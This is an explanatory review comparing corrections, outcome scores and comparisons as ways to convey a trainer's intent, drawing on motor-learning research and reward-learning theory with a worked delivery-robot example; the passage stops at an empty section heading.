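# Corrections, scores or comparisons: which feedback best conveys a trainer's intent to a learner

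## What a trainer can tell a learner, and how success is measured

A trainer who wants a learner to improve has to report back on what the learner did. Tennis coaches do this for players, physical therapists for stroke patients, and paid raters for the language models behind chatbots. The trainer can also be an AI, since developers now often have one language model judge another's work. *Feedback* is whatever the trainer conveys to the learner during or after an attempt.

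Feedback has to convey the trainer's *intent*, meaning what the trainer wants the learner to do, including in situations the feedback never covered. Those situations are the main source of difficulty. A coach can comment on forty serves this afternoon, but she cares about the serves her player will hit next spring, in the wind, against someone left-handed. She hopes the player will learn her standard from those comments. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies a similar idea to robots. It treats a shove, a press of the off switch and even a fully written-out goal as only evidence about what a person wants.

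### Three channels and a delivery robot

Trainers can give three main kinds of feedback. *Action-level feedback* concerns a single action or step. The trainer can judge the step or give a *correction* by supplying a better one. A correction can also replace a longer stretch, up to a whole path. An *outcome score* is a number or a pass/fail mark for a whole attempt. A *comparison* is a judgment that one attempt, or one segment of an attempt, is better than another.

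Take a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. Three routes lead to the same door:

| Route | Steps | Steps on carpet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 14 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 1 |

The trainer dislikes delay a little and carpet damage more, but the robot starts without this information. Suppose it drives route A. With action-level feedback, the trainer says "No" as the wheels reach the carpet, or corrects the robot by saying "Turn left here and go around." With an outcome score, she waits until the parcel has arrived and says "3 out of 10." A comparison requires a second delivery, so she also watches the robot drive route B and then says "The second one was better."

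None of these messages mentions carpet, and each leaves something unclear. "3 out of 10" covers all ten steps, so the learner can't tell which four caused the trouble. Working out which actions caused a good or bad result is the problem of *credit assignment*. "The second one was better" has another possible explanation, because B is also four steps longer than A and a trainer who preferred longer routes would have said the same. From "No" at the edge of the carpet, the learner can tell where the problem is, but not whether carpet is forbidden or only undesirable. That matters for route C, which crosses one step of carpet and is two steps shorter than B. Whether C is better than B depends on *how much* more the trainer minds damage than delay.

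### The vocabulary of two fields

In machine learning, a *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt, such as a single drive along route A, and a *segment* is any unbroken stretch of a trajectory. A *reward function* formally represents the trainer's goal by assigning a value to behaviour. The robot's reward function subtracts points for each step, and more for each step on carpet.

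In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and an engineer usually writes the reward function beforehand. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward function is learned from people's judgements instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. People answer queries about the learner's behaviour, typically by saying which of two segments is better. Their answers train a *reward model*, which predicts how the trainer would judge new behaviour. The policy then learns from those predictions, so it receives the trainer's intent only indirectly.

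Psychologists who study movement call what a person senses for herself, such as the feel of her arm as she throws and the sight of where the ball goes, *intrinsic* feedback. Feedback from outside, such as a coach's comments, is *augmented*. Augmented feedback about how far a movement met its goal is *knowledge of results* (KR), and augmented feedback about how the learner made the movement is *knowledge of performance* (KP). In *Augmented feedback and motor learning*, Haywood and Getchell give the example of a softball pitcher, for whom "Your pitch was low and outside" is KR and "You released the ball too early" is KP.

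KR and KP correspond only loosely to outcome scores and action-level feedback. Both of the coach's remarks can follow a single pitch, so they differ in subject matter rather than in how much behavior they cover. "Low and outside" also gives the direction of the miss, which a score alone does not. An umpire's "Strike!" is also KR, but it is much closer to a pass/fail mark.

A bigger difference between the fields is whether the learner already knows the goal. The pitcher knows that she is supposed to throw a strike, and her coach helps her do it, while the delivery robot has no such goal until the feedback supplies one. Kaufmann and colleagues make a similar distinction within machine learning, between outside information that only helps an agent achieve its task and feedback that defines the task. Experiments on pitchers can show which messages improve a skill, but they are weaker evidence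 about which messages would reveal a goal that the learner doesn't know.

### Unit, content, delay and frequency

People often describe feedback as "fine-grained" or "coarse" and mean several things at once. Strictly, *granularity* is the size of the unit that a piece of feedback judges: an action, a step, a segment, a whole attempt or a block of attempts. The content of the message is a separate matter, as the delivery robot's trainer can demonstrate:

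| Content of the message | About one step | About a whole route |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | "No." | "Not acceptable." |
| A number | "Minus two for that." | "3 out of 10." |
| An ordering | "Left beats straight on." | "B was better than A." |
| A better alternative | "Turn left here." | "Take B next time." |
| A reason | "That wears out the carpet." | "Quick, but four steps on carpet." |

The feedback in the bottom right cell is probably the most useful in the table, though its unit is the coarsest. The feedback in the top left cell has a fine unit but contains almost no information.

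In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a 2026 paper, a small language model writes 1,000-word short stories and a much stronger one judges each story as a whole. The judge writes detailed reasoning about the story's merits before giving a score, and the researchers count all of that reasoning as feedback. The score alone conveys much less. It is also slightly inconsistent, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100 when the judge grades the same task repeatedly.

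In *process supervision*, annotators judge each step of a solution, such as each line of a mathematical argument, whereas in *outcome supervision* they judge only the final answer. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that process supervision typically keeps a score for each step and drops the words. They rank training methods by how much of the trainer's language they keep, with full critiques first, then step scores, and preferences between two responses last. Some of this loss happens after the trainer has given feedback. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), judges supply critiques, suggestions and separate scores for different qualities of an output, all of which standard training methods reduce to one number.

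A trainer can vary the delay and frequency of feedback independently of its unit and content. In *The Role of Augmented Feedback on Motor Learning*, Moinuddin, Goel and Sethi (2021) distinguish *concurrent* feedback, given during an attempt, from *terminal* feedback, given after it. Frequency can vary too, as when a coach comments on every throw or on every fifth. A trainer can say "no" to one of the robot's steps at once or in a review the next morning, and can score a whole route after every delivery or after every tenth.

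Real training programmes tend to change several of these properties together. *Effects of two neuromuscular training programs on running biomechanics with load carriage*, a trial protocol, is one example. Early on, participants hear what they should do (*prescriptive* feedback) before, during and after each set of exercises. Later they hear what they did (*descriptive* feedback), only afterwards, and eventually only after the last set. This may well be sensible coaching, since the plan is to let people work out their own corrections. The trial is not designed to test the schedule, because both groups follow the same one. But anyone who compared it with a different schedule could not tell whether content, delay or frequency had made the difference.

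The choice of unit also affects the trainer. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a coarse unit gives people more context for their judgment and covers more behaviour at a time, but makes credit assignment harder. Fine units are easier to learn from but often tedious to judge. People may also mark the short-term actions that are easy to judge and never convey what they want over the long run, a concern the survey takes from work in which people marked moments of progress and regress within a single recording.

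### Classifications of human feedback

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether the person means to evaluate, to instruct, to describe, or nothing in particular.
- **Expression:** explicit (a button, a slider) or implicit (a gesture, a frown).
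- **Engagement:** whether the person volunteers the feedback or answers a query.
- **Target relation:** absolute, about one thing, or relative, about several.
- **Content level:** about particular behaviour, about some feature of it, or about the circumstances ("my eyesight is bad").
- **Target actuality:** about behaviour the person observed or about something hypothetical.
- **Temporal granularity:** about a single state or action, a segment, an episode, or behaviour in general.
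- **Choice set size:** two options, a scale or ranking, or practically unlimited options.
- **Exclusivity:** the learner's only source of feedback or one of several.

"Intent" in this list means the purpose of a message, which is narrower than the trainer's intent as defined above. The three channels differ mainly in target relation, temporal granularity and choice set size. Choice set size also affects how much information a message can carry. Someone comparing two attempts has only two options, while someone pushing a robot's arm onto a better path chooses from a continuum.

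The nine dimensions leave out delay and frequency, which is a little surprising because psychologists have spent decades studying how soon and how often to give feedback. Latency appears in a companion list of seven qualities of good feedback, as one of many terms that Metz and colleagues group under "ease".

Other researchers classify feedback differently. Kaufmann and colleagues use six attributes, while *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) uses four types (evaluative, corrective, guidance and implicit) and treats granularity as a separate dimension. The schemes don't always agree on where a given kind of feedback belongs. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes corrections as typically covering single states or short segments, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues place "improvements", their nearest equivalent, at the level of a whole episode.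 Both make sense, since a trainer can replace one turn or an entire route. All of these schemes classify what researchers have tried, and a method's inclusion is not evidence that it works.

### Four measures of success

Anyone who claims that one kind of feedback conveys intent better than another has to say what counts as success. Researchers use at least four measures:

1. performance while the feedback lasts;
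2. performance after the feedback stops;
3. transfer to new situations;
4. recovery of the goal itself.

Performance during training is the easiest to see, but it misleads people. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, use "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support later use, and "performance" for temporary fluctuations observed during or right after practice. Their review covers many experiments in which the two move in opposite directions. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, describe an experiment in which people memorised names and took three practice tests on each. When the tests on a name came back to back, people got about 95% right during practice and 33% half an hour later. When four or five other items came between tests, they got about 43% right during practice and 41% half an hour later. The experiment varied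 spacing, not feedback, but practice scores can mislead a trainer in the same way, and Schmidt and Bjork add that organisations may evaluate trainers on those scores.

The standard remedy is a *retention test*, a later test without feedback, which distinguishes lasting learning from the temporary help feedback gives. The delay before the test varies between studies. *Rowing Simulator Modulates Water Density to Foster Motor Learning* uses short-term retention tests on the day of training and long-term ones at least 24 hours afterwards, while *From generative-AI feedback to sport skill learning* uses a 14-day delay.

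Sometimes the ranking flips as soon as the feedback goes away. In *Bimanual Coordination Learning with Different Augmented Feedback Modalities and Information Types*, 22 people practised coordinating their two hands with one of three kinds of feedback. The group with a Lissajous display, which plots one hand's position against the other's, was clearly the most accurate at the end of practice. Without the display its error jumped by 29 degrees, and it fell behind a group that had practised with colour feedback, whose error *dropped* by about 8 degrees. The groups were tiny and the test came immediately, so this is thin evidence about lasting skill. Still, a researcher who had stopped at the end of practice would have picked the wrong winner. (The *guidance hypothesis*, the claim that frequent feedback helps during practice but makes learners depend on it, would predict a reversal of this sort.)

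Many studies leave out the later test. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI-based real-time feedback on students' motor-skill performance*, pooled 11 studies from physical education and found that students with AI feedback ended up about 1.5 standard deviations ahead on average, a very large gap. The results varied so much that AI feedback could plausibly bring no benefit in a new setting. None of the pooled outcomes measured delayed retention or transfer, so a school can't tell from this average whether the students learned anything that lasts.

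Transfer matters more directly for intent, because intent covers situations that the feedback didn't. Schmidt and Bjork count generalisation as one measure of learning, and would judge a training method by how well people do on a new version of the task or under new conditions, such as a noisy workplace after a quiet classroom. For the delivery robot, the equivalent is a different floor with the carpet somewhere else. Suppose the robot has learned from "B was better than A" that longer routes are better. On the old floor it keeps choosing B over A, with or without a trainer present, so nobody notices a problem. On a new floor where the longest route runs across the carpet, it drives over the carpet, which the trainer wanted it to avoid.

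Checking whether the learner has recovered the goal itself would catch that mistake before the robot changed floors. Researchers can do this in simulations, where they choose the true reward function. One measure is how many candidate reward functions still fit the feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) aims to reduce this remaining ambiguity. Jeon and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small grid world containing a rug. A comparison between two paths rules out every reward function under which driving on the rug is good, but it rules out nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. Likewise, routes A, B and C all end at the same door, so no comparison among them could show that the trainer wants the parcel delivered at all.

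With real trainers, researchers have no known correct answer to check the learner against. Metz and colleagues caution that a true reward function may not exist when people's preferences are subjective and possibly inconsistent, as in matters of taste. Researchers then have to judge success by how the learner behaves in new situations, and by whether the trainer, after seeing that behaviour, agrees that it is what she meant.

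## Theory: what each kind of feedback reveals about the trainer's goal

When the delivery robot's trainer says "The second one was better," she chooses one of two possible answers. Jeon and colleagues treat many other kinds of feedback as choices too. In their framework, *reward-rational choice*, a trainer who corrects, praises, compares or switches the robot off is always choosing one option from a set, and she tends to choose options that serve her goal. Because these different kinds of feedback all take the same form, a learner can calculate how much each one narrows down the goal.

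### Feedback as a noisy choice

To interpret a choice, a learner needs to know the set of options and the robot behaviour that each option stands for, which Jeon and colleagues call its *grounding*. In a comparison both are obvious, since the trainer sees two routes and names one. With an off switch, she can press it or leave it alone. Pressing it stands for a trajectory in which the robot stops and stays put, and leaving it alone stands for whatever the robot was about to do. In a *demonstration*, where the trainer performs the task herself, the options are all the trajectories she could have shown.

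Trainers make mistakes, so the framework assumes only that they choose better options more often. If r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, the trainer picks c with probability

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) ÷ [the sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in the set]

The *rationality parameter* β (beta) controls how reliably the trainer picks the best option. She picks at random when β = 0 and almost never errs when β is large. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that she settles for choices that fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average, and by assuming as little as possible about her beyond that.

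With only two options, the formula becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × [r(B) − r(A)]))

Only the difference in reward matters. If B is 8 points better than A, the trainer prefers B 99.97% of the time when β is 1, but only 69% of the time when β is 0.1.

The learner uses the formula in reverse to infer the reward function from the trainer's choice. It starts with many candidate reward functions and gives more weight to those under which that choice was likely. When β is very large, the calculation simplifies to a hard constraint that the chosen option must be at least as good as every other option in the set.

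Corrections are harder to interpret, because nobody sees the options the trainer chose from. Suppose a person pushes a robot's arm onto a different path. Jeon and colleagues describe two readings of the push. In the first, her options were all the pushes she could have given, so her push must have led to a better path than any other push would have. In the second, which they call an *improvement*, her only options were the robot's original path and the new one. The learner can infer far more about her goal from the first reading, but that reading is riskier because the learner may be wrong about which alternatives she considered.

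### The delivery robot's goal, worked out

The robot's three routes make these differences concrete. Let a be the cost of each step and b the extra cost of each step on carpet:

reward = −(a × steps) − (b × carpet steps)

Route A then has a reward of −10a − 4b, route B has −14a, and route C has −12a − b. (The formula has no term for delivery because all three routes deliver the parcel.) If the trainer prefers B to A, then −14a is greater than −10a − 4b, which simplifies to b > a. The other results follow in the same way:

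| Feedback | What the robot can infer | What the inference assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "Delivered" for any route | Nothing about a or b | The mark records arrival, not approval |
| B is better than A | b > a | The trainer made no slip |
| Take C instead of A | b > 2a/3 | She means that C is better than A, not that C is best |
| A demonstration of B | b > 2a | She considered all three routes and showed the best |
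| −22 for A and −14 for B | a = 1 and b = 3 | She reports exact rewards on a scale the robot knows |

All of these inferences also depend on the robot correctly assuming that only steps and carpet matter and that a is positive, which rules out a trainer who likes long routes.

What the robot infers from a correction depends on which options it thinks the trainer considered. Suppose the trainer's true values are a = 1 and b = 3, so that B is best, but she suggests C because it is the first improvement that comes to mind. If the robot treats C only as an improvement on the route it took, it infers b > 2a/3, which is true. If it assumes that she chose the best of all three routes, it also infers that C beats B, which requires b < 2a. This rules out her true values, so the robot will keep taking C even though she prefers B.

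A "No" at the edge of the carpet carries less information than any of these corrections. Jeon and colleagues interpret punishment as a sign that the robot did worse than the trainer expected, since experiments suggest that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. "No" implies b > a if she expected route B, but only b > 2a/3 if she expected C. Because "No" doesn't reveal which route she expected, the robot can rely only on the weaker result.

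Exact scores do best in the table, but they need the strongest assumption, that the robot knows the trainer's scale. A trainer who says "3 out of 10" hasn't told the robot what a point is worth or which route would earn a zero. If both are unknown, scores for two routes show only which one she prefers. A third score lets the robot work out the ratio of b to a without knowing the scale. With a = 1 and b = 3, C's reward lies seven-eighths of the way from A's to B's on any scale she uses, and only b = 3a gives that fraction. Small scoring errors do limited damage. If the trainer scores B one point too high or too low in the original pair, the robot estimates that a carpet step is penalized about 3.4 or 2.6 times as much as an ordinary step, and it still chooses B.

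### Five queries and unlimited queries

On this floor, a single demonstration of B lets the robot infer that b > 2a. If the trainer instead compared every pair of routes without error, she would say that B beats A, B beats C and C beats A, and from these three comparisons together the robot would infer the same thing.

Larian, Lin and colleagues examine this trade-off more generally in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They simulated an error-free trainer in a small grid world with two kinds of cell, where the learner had to work out the value of each kind. They measured the share of possible value pairs that still fitted the feedback. With five queries, demonstrations left the smallest share, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited queries, the order was comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

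Demonstrations do well early because each one adds many constraints. At every cell the trainer passes through, her move must be at least as good as every move she didn't make. Each piece of the other three kinds of feedback adds only one constraint. But demonstrations only rank the best behaviour above the rest, however many the trainer gives. With comparisons, she can rank two bad attempts, which may add information about how much she minds each fault.

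The reversal is a result about the limit. Larian and colleagues also tested budgets from 1 to 20 queries, with 100 random samples at each, and demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every budget. Comparisons came close from about 15 queries on, while corrections and emergency stops levelled off well above both. (How many labels a learner needs is the subject of the next section.)

The result that comparisons beat corrections is less impressive than it sounds, because it follows almost directly from the definitions. Larian and colleagues define a correction as a statement that a new attempt is better than the robot's own attempt from the same starting point. A comparison can pair any two attempts, wherever they start, so corrections are a special case of comparisons and can never do better. The proof that comparisons do strictly better requires at least two possible starting points, and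 some ranking across starting points that the same-start rankings don't already imply.

The delivery robot always starts from the same place, so its trainer could correct A to C and then C to B, and the robot would learn as much as it could from comparisons. Comparisons would also lose their advantage if a trainer only compared attempts with the same start. This is common in practice, since people who rate chatbots usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Comparing across starting points is also a strange task, because the trainer would have to weigh a short, easy delivery with one step on carpet against a long, difficult one with none. The result therefore shows that rankings across different starting points are informative if a trainer can give them reliably, but not that "B was better than A" is inherently a better message than "take B instead of A."

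The low ranking of corrections with few queries also depends on how a correction is interpreted. Larian and colleagues use the "improvement" reading, in which each correction adds one constraint. Under the other reading, the trainer's push is better than all the pushes they didn't give, so a single correction can rule out many possible goals. In Jeon and colleagues' grid world with a rug, a correction interpreted this way was about as informative as a demonstration, except that it revealed nothing about the value of reaching the goal.

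The choice of query can matter more than the type of feedback. Larian and colleagues ran a second test on grids containing lava. When they drew queries at random, emergency stops taught the learner more than comparisons did. The simulated trainer pressed stop just before the robot entered the lava, the worst thing it could do, whereas two random trajectories seldom differed in how much lava they touched. The researchers then used an algorithm that picks a varied set of layouts, then queries that each add a new constraint. With those queries, the learner made essentially no serious mistakes on unseen layouts, whether it learned from demonstrations, corrections or comparisons.

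Jeon and colleagues had earlier let a learner choose which kind of feedback to request, always picking the kind it expected to rule out the most possible goals. In their grid worlds, demonstrations were more useful at first, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning. Using both was more accurate than using demonstrations alone and faster than using comparisons alone. This suggests starting with demonstrations and finishing with comparisons, but whether that order is best depends on how often the trainer makes mistakes.

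### Trainers who make mistakes

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) measured how much information a learner could expect from the best available query of each type, for trainers with different values of β. Demonstrations were the most informative when the trainer was reliable (high β). When she made many mistakes (low β), comparisons were more informative, even though β was the same for demonstrations and comparisons.

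The paper illustrates this with a toy example. The trainer cares about one of several possible things, and each has a few options with extreme consequences and many with mild ones. When giving a demonstration, she can pick any option. If she picks almost at random, she will usually land on a mild or irrelevant one, and the learner gains little. A comparison can limit her to two extreme options, so even an unreliable answer gives the learner some information. But the learner has to guess which of the possible things to ask about, and a comparison about the wrong one is wasted. In this example, comparisons are more informative below about β = 1 and demonstrations are more informative above it, with a sharp switch between the two.

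The value β = 1 has no special significance, though. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so a value of β is meaningful only once the scale of the rewards is fixed. The position of the switch also depends on the options. If the trainer might care about only one thing, comparisons between the extreme options do best at every value of β in the toy example. But in other settings too, mistakes hurt a channel more when it gives the trainer many uninformative ways to answer.

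A learner also has to estimate β, and Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating it does much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the delivery robot's trainer has true values of a = 1 and b = 3, so B is one point better than C, but she says by mistake that C is better. If the robot assumes β = 1, it calculates that someone with her goal would give this answer 27% of the time, so it still considers that goal plausible. If it assumes β = 5, the probability is 0.7%, and the robot nearly rules out the correct goal because of one mistake. This probability shrinks roughly exponentially as the assumed β increases. If the trainer never errs, the true reward function is always among the best-fitting ones, even when the robot assumes too low a β.

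Ghosal and colleagues tried this with seven people, each of whom gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known reward functions. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by giving people slippery controls. Estimating β separately for each channel gave better results from demonstrations than assuming β = 1, and made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which channel to use, because a learner that overestimates the reliability of demonstrations keeps requesting them. The study was small and one channel was designed to be difficult, so it doesn't show which channel is more reliable in general. It does suggest that a learner should test how reliable its trainer is in each channel before deciding what to ask her.

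### What no amount of feedback can settle

More data from a reliable trainer doesn't always remove ambiguity about the trainer's goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function *partially identifiable* when several reward functions would produce exactly the same feedback, even in unlimited quantities. The paper compares two kinds of feedback by which reward functions each cannot distinguish. If any two reward functions that produce the same feedback of the first kind also produce the same feedback of the second kind, the first kind is no more ambiguous than the second.

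Ambiguity is sometimes harmless. After a demonstration of B, the robot knows only that b > 2a, which leaves infinitely many possibilities, but B is the best route under all of them. Skalse and colleagues would say that choosing a route on this floor *tolerates* the ambiguity. But on another floor it might matter. Suppose a short route there crosses one step of carpet, and avoiding the carpet takes four extra steps. The detour is worthwhile only if b > 4a, and the robot can't tell whether that is true from what it learned on the first floor.

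Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless in any environment. If five points are added to the reward whenever the robot enters the lift lobby and subtracted whenever it leaves, every route through the lobby gains five points and then loses them, so the totals don't change. This is an example of *potential shaping*, in which each situation has a credit that the robot receives on arrival and gives back on departure. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the same limit for expert demonstrations, which can reveal the reward function only up to such credits.

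Skalse and colleagues also found that noisy comparisons can reveal almost as much as exact scores. With unlimited data, exact scores determine the total reward of every attempt the robot could make, while noisy comparisons determine it up to a constant added to every attempt. Noise helps because people choose the worse option more often when it is only slightly worse. Suppose the robot's trainer has a = 1, b = 3 and β = 1, and compares the same routes thousands of times. She will prefer B to C about 73% of the time and B to A 99.97% of the time. The robot can work out from those two frequencies that b = 3a, even if it doesn't know β. If she never made mistakes, she would prefer B every time, and the robot would learn only that b > 2a.

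This depends on the trainer making mistakes in exactly the way the formula assumes. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers a trainer who sometimes pays little attention and falls back on a default answer. The odds that she prefers one route to another then depend on how much better it is, how closely she is looking, and which way she leans without thinking. If she picks B over C 73% of the time, she may value B slightly more, or she may see no difference and tend to choose whichever route she watched last. For any set of rewards, there are some default leanings that fit her answers perfectly. Neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model can separate these explanations unless the researcher adds some assumption or evidence about her attention and defaults. (Experiments on what people actually mean by their feedback come later.)

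The assumption about how the trainer judges behaviour also matters. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites work by Knox and colleagues on two models of how people compare segments of behaviour. In one, people judge a segment by its total reward. In the other, they judge it by *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. A learner can identify the reward function better if people judge by regret.

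Demonstrations have a similar weakness. Most of the theory assumes that people discount the future *exponentially*, by the same proportion for each unit of delay. Behavioural research suggests that they discount *hyperbolically*, steeply at first and more gently later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate) proves that demonstrations from such people are generally not enough to identify even the best policy. This is more serious than the harmless ambiguity above, because the learner may end up doing the wrong thing.

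The environment also limits what feedback can reveal. Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave ambiguity that matters in a second, whenever the second offers a contrast that the first doesn't. If no route on the robot's floor has stairs, the trainer can rank those routes forever without revealing how much she minds stairs. Ambiguity can remain even without a new feature. Routes on the robot's first floor differ in both length and carpet, yet b could still be anything above 2a. In 200 randomly generated layouts with the same two kinds of cell, Larian and colleagues found that complete sets of optimal demonstrations tightly constrained the reward in some layouts and barely constrained it in others.

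Changing the environment can therefore reveal more about the trainer's goal when further feedback in the old one can't. On the floor with the four-step detour, a trainer with a = 1 and b = 3 would prefer the short route across the carpet, from which the robot can infer that b < 4a. Together with the first floor, this gives 2a < b < 4a, and further floors could narrow the range again. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers the same problem in economics, likewise suggests experiments that show how people's behaviour changes between environments. It also points out that a reward equal to the logarithm of how often a person takes each action always reproduces her behaviour perfectly but is generally not her true reward, so fitting past behaviour is weak evidence that a reward is correct.

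Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that a kind of feedback fails Skalse and colleagues' test if even one remaining reward function leads to a different decision, however small the loss. They propose calculating the worst loss that the remaining ambiguity could cause and making the choice that minimizes it.

In one illustration, a simulated person called Alice likes, to different degrees, passing balls, squares and triangles on a road. The learner has to estimate how strongly she prefers one way of driving to another, and the true value is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback (one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories), any value from −0.62 to 1.02 is still possible, so the learner can't tell which way of driving she prefers. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong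 by at most 0.82. A learner that picks any reward function consistent with the feedback, as most existing methods do, can be wrong by up to 1.64.

### Combining channels

Different channels leave different parts of the trainer's goal uncertain, so a learner can often do better with several. The "delivered" mark gave the robot no information about a or b, but a "not delivered" mark after a failed attempt could show that the trainer wants the parcel to arrive, which comparisons among the three routes cannot show. In Jeon and colleagues' framework, the learner combines channels by multiplying the probabilities of all the choices it has seen, each with its own β.

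The trainer's choice of which kind of feedback to give can also be evidence of her goal. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot near lava whose trainer could either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every available correction still crossed the lava, so switching the robot off showed that avoiding lava mattered more to her than reaching the goal. In another, she corrected the robot when she could have switched it off, which showed that she wanted it to arrive. A learner that took this choice into account inferred the goal more accurately than one that considered only the feedback itself. But when the simulated trainer chose at random, the same reasoning misled the learner, and Jeon and colleagues advise against using it with people who don't choose their kind of feedback carefully.

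## Theory: how much feedback a learner needs at each level of detail

Trainers have limited time, so one way to compare types of feedback is to count the *bits* of information each message carries. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, and a message with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits.

Suppose the delivery robot also sorts 20 parcels into four bins, and the trainer has one bin in mind for each parcel. Each attempt has 20 steps, with four possible actions at each step. There are 4²⁰ ways to sort the parcels, about 1.1 trillion, so the robot needs 40 bits of information to identify the right one.

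| Feedback | Most bits it can carry | Amount that always suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail mark (a pass needs all 20 right) | 1 | About 1.1 trillion attempts |
| Comparison of two attempts (more right is better) | 1 | 60 comparisons |
| Number of parcels in the right bin | 4.4 | 41 attempts |
| Right/wrong mark on each step | 20 | 3 attempts |
| The right bin for each parcel | 40 | 1 attempt |

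With comparisons, the robot can find each parcel's bin by running a knockout tournament between attempts that differ only in where that parcel goes. The right bin always wins, so three comparisons per parcel are enough. If the trainer instead reports how many parcels are in the right bin, the robot can move one parcel at a time and see whether that total changes, which takes at most two further attempts per parcel.

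The bit counts are ceilings because a message carries the maximum number of bits only if all its possible values are equally likely. A robot that sorts at random will fail all but one time in 1.1 trillion, so it learns almost nothing from "fail". Pass/fail marks therefore do much worse than comparisons here, despite having the same ceiling. Right/wrong marks also fall below their ceiling, because a robot sorting at random is right only a quarter of the time. Each mark then carries about 0.8 bits, which gives 16 bits per attempt instead of 20.

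The bits a learner receives also may not describe the trainer's goal. Suppose the trainer wants the parcels sorted by floor. If she names the bin for each of 20 parcels, a robot that memorises her answers has received 40 bits and still doesn't know where to put the twenty-first parcel. And if she doesn't care whether a magazine goes into bin 1 or bin 2 but has to name one, part of her answer is arbitrary.

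### Why outcome scores look so expensive

Credit assignment from outcome scores is hardest in long tasks, where many combinations of actions could have led to the same result, as Chen, Jia and colleagues point out in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

The usual argument that outcome scores therefore require far more data concerns *offline* learning, in which the learner has only a fixed set of recorded attempts. To estimate how well a new policy would do, the learner needs records of the kind of behaviour that policy would produce. Theorists measure this *coverage* by dividing how often the new policy does something by how often the recorded policy did it. A large ratio means poor coverage.

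Suppose the recorded robot sorted at random. The right bin for any one parcel appears in a quarter of the records, so the ratio for single actions is 4. The right sorting of all 20 parcels appears once in 1.1 trillion records, so the ratio for whole trajectories is 1.1 trillion. A learner with step rewards needs coverage only of single actions, but one with outcome scores seems to need coverage of whole trajectories, because its labels apply only to those.

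### The theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this last inference is wrong under certain conditions. They assume that an attempt's score is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps, and that the true reward function is among the candidates the learner considers. The learner picks the candidate whose summed step rewards best match the recorded scores. It can then fill in the missing step rewards and use any ordinary offline method.

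Let H be the number of steps (the *horizon*), n the number of recorded attempts, N the number of candidate reward functions and C the coverage ratio for single actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards misjudge the value of a new policy by at most a constant times

H^1.5 × √(C × log(N/δ) ÷ n)

The ratio for whole trajectories doesn't appear. If C stays the same, doubling the number of steps multiplies the attempts required for the same accuracy by 8. In the sorting task, going from 20 parcels to 40 multiplies the ratio for whole trajectories by 1.1 trillion.

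The result is surprising because the learner might give parcel 5 too much credit and parcel 6 too little, and still predict every total correctly. The proof shows that harmful errors of this kind can't persist if the predicted totals are accurate. Jia and colleagues assume that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action, so once a situation is fixed, the steps before and after it vary independently. If the learner's error on the steps before a situation that is common in the records varied a lot, its error on the later steps couldn't reliably cancel it, and the predicted totals would be wrong. The totals can therefore be accurate only if the errors before and after each common situation are nearly constant.

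Situations where this fails must be rare in the records, and the new policy can visit them at most C times as often as they occur there. Most of its attempts avoid them entirely, so its total error stays small. The remaining errors, such as one extra point for every bin for parcel 5 and one point fewer for every bin for parcel 6, are harmless because, like potential shaping, they don't change which policy is best.

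Jia and colleagues prove a similar result for comparisons, assuming the trainer follows the Bradley–Terry model. Their bound depends on H in the same way, but it also grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, because when one option almost always wins, the comparisons give little information about how much better it is.

### What the theorem leaves out

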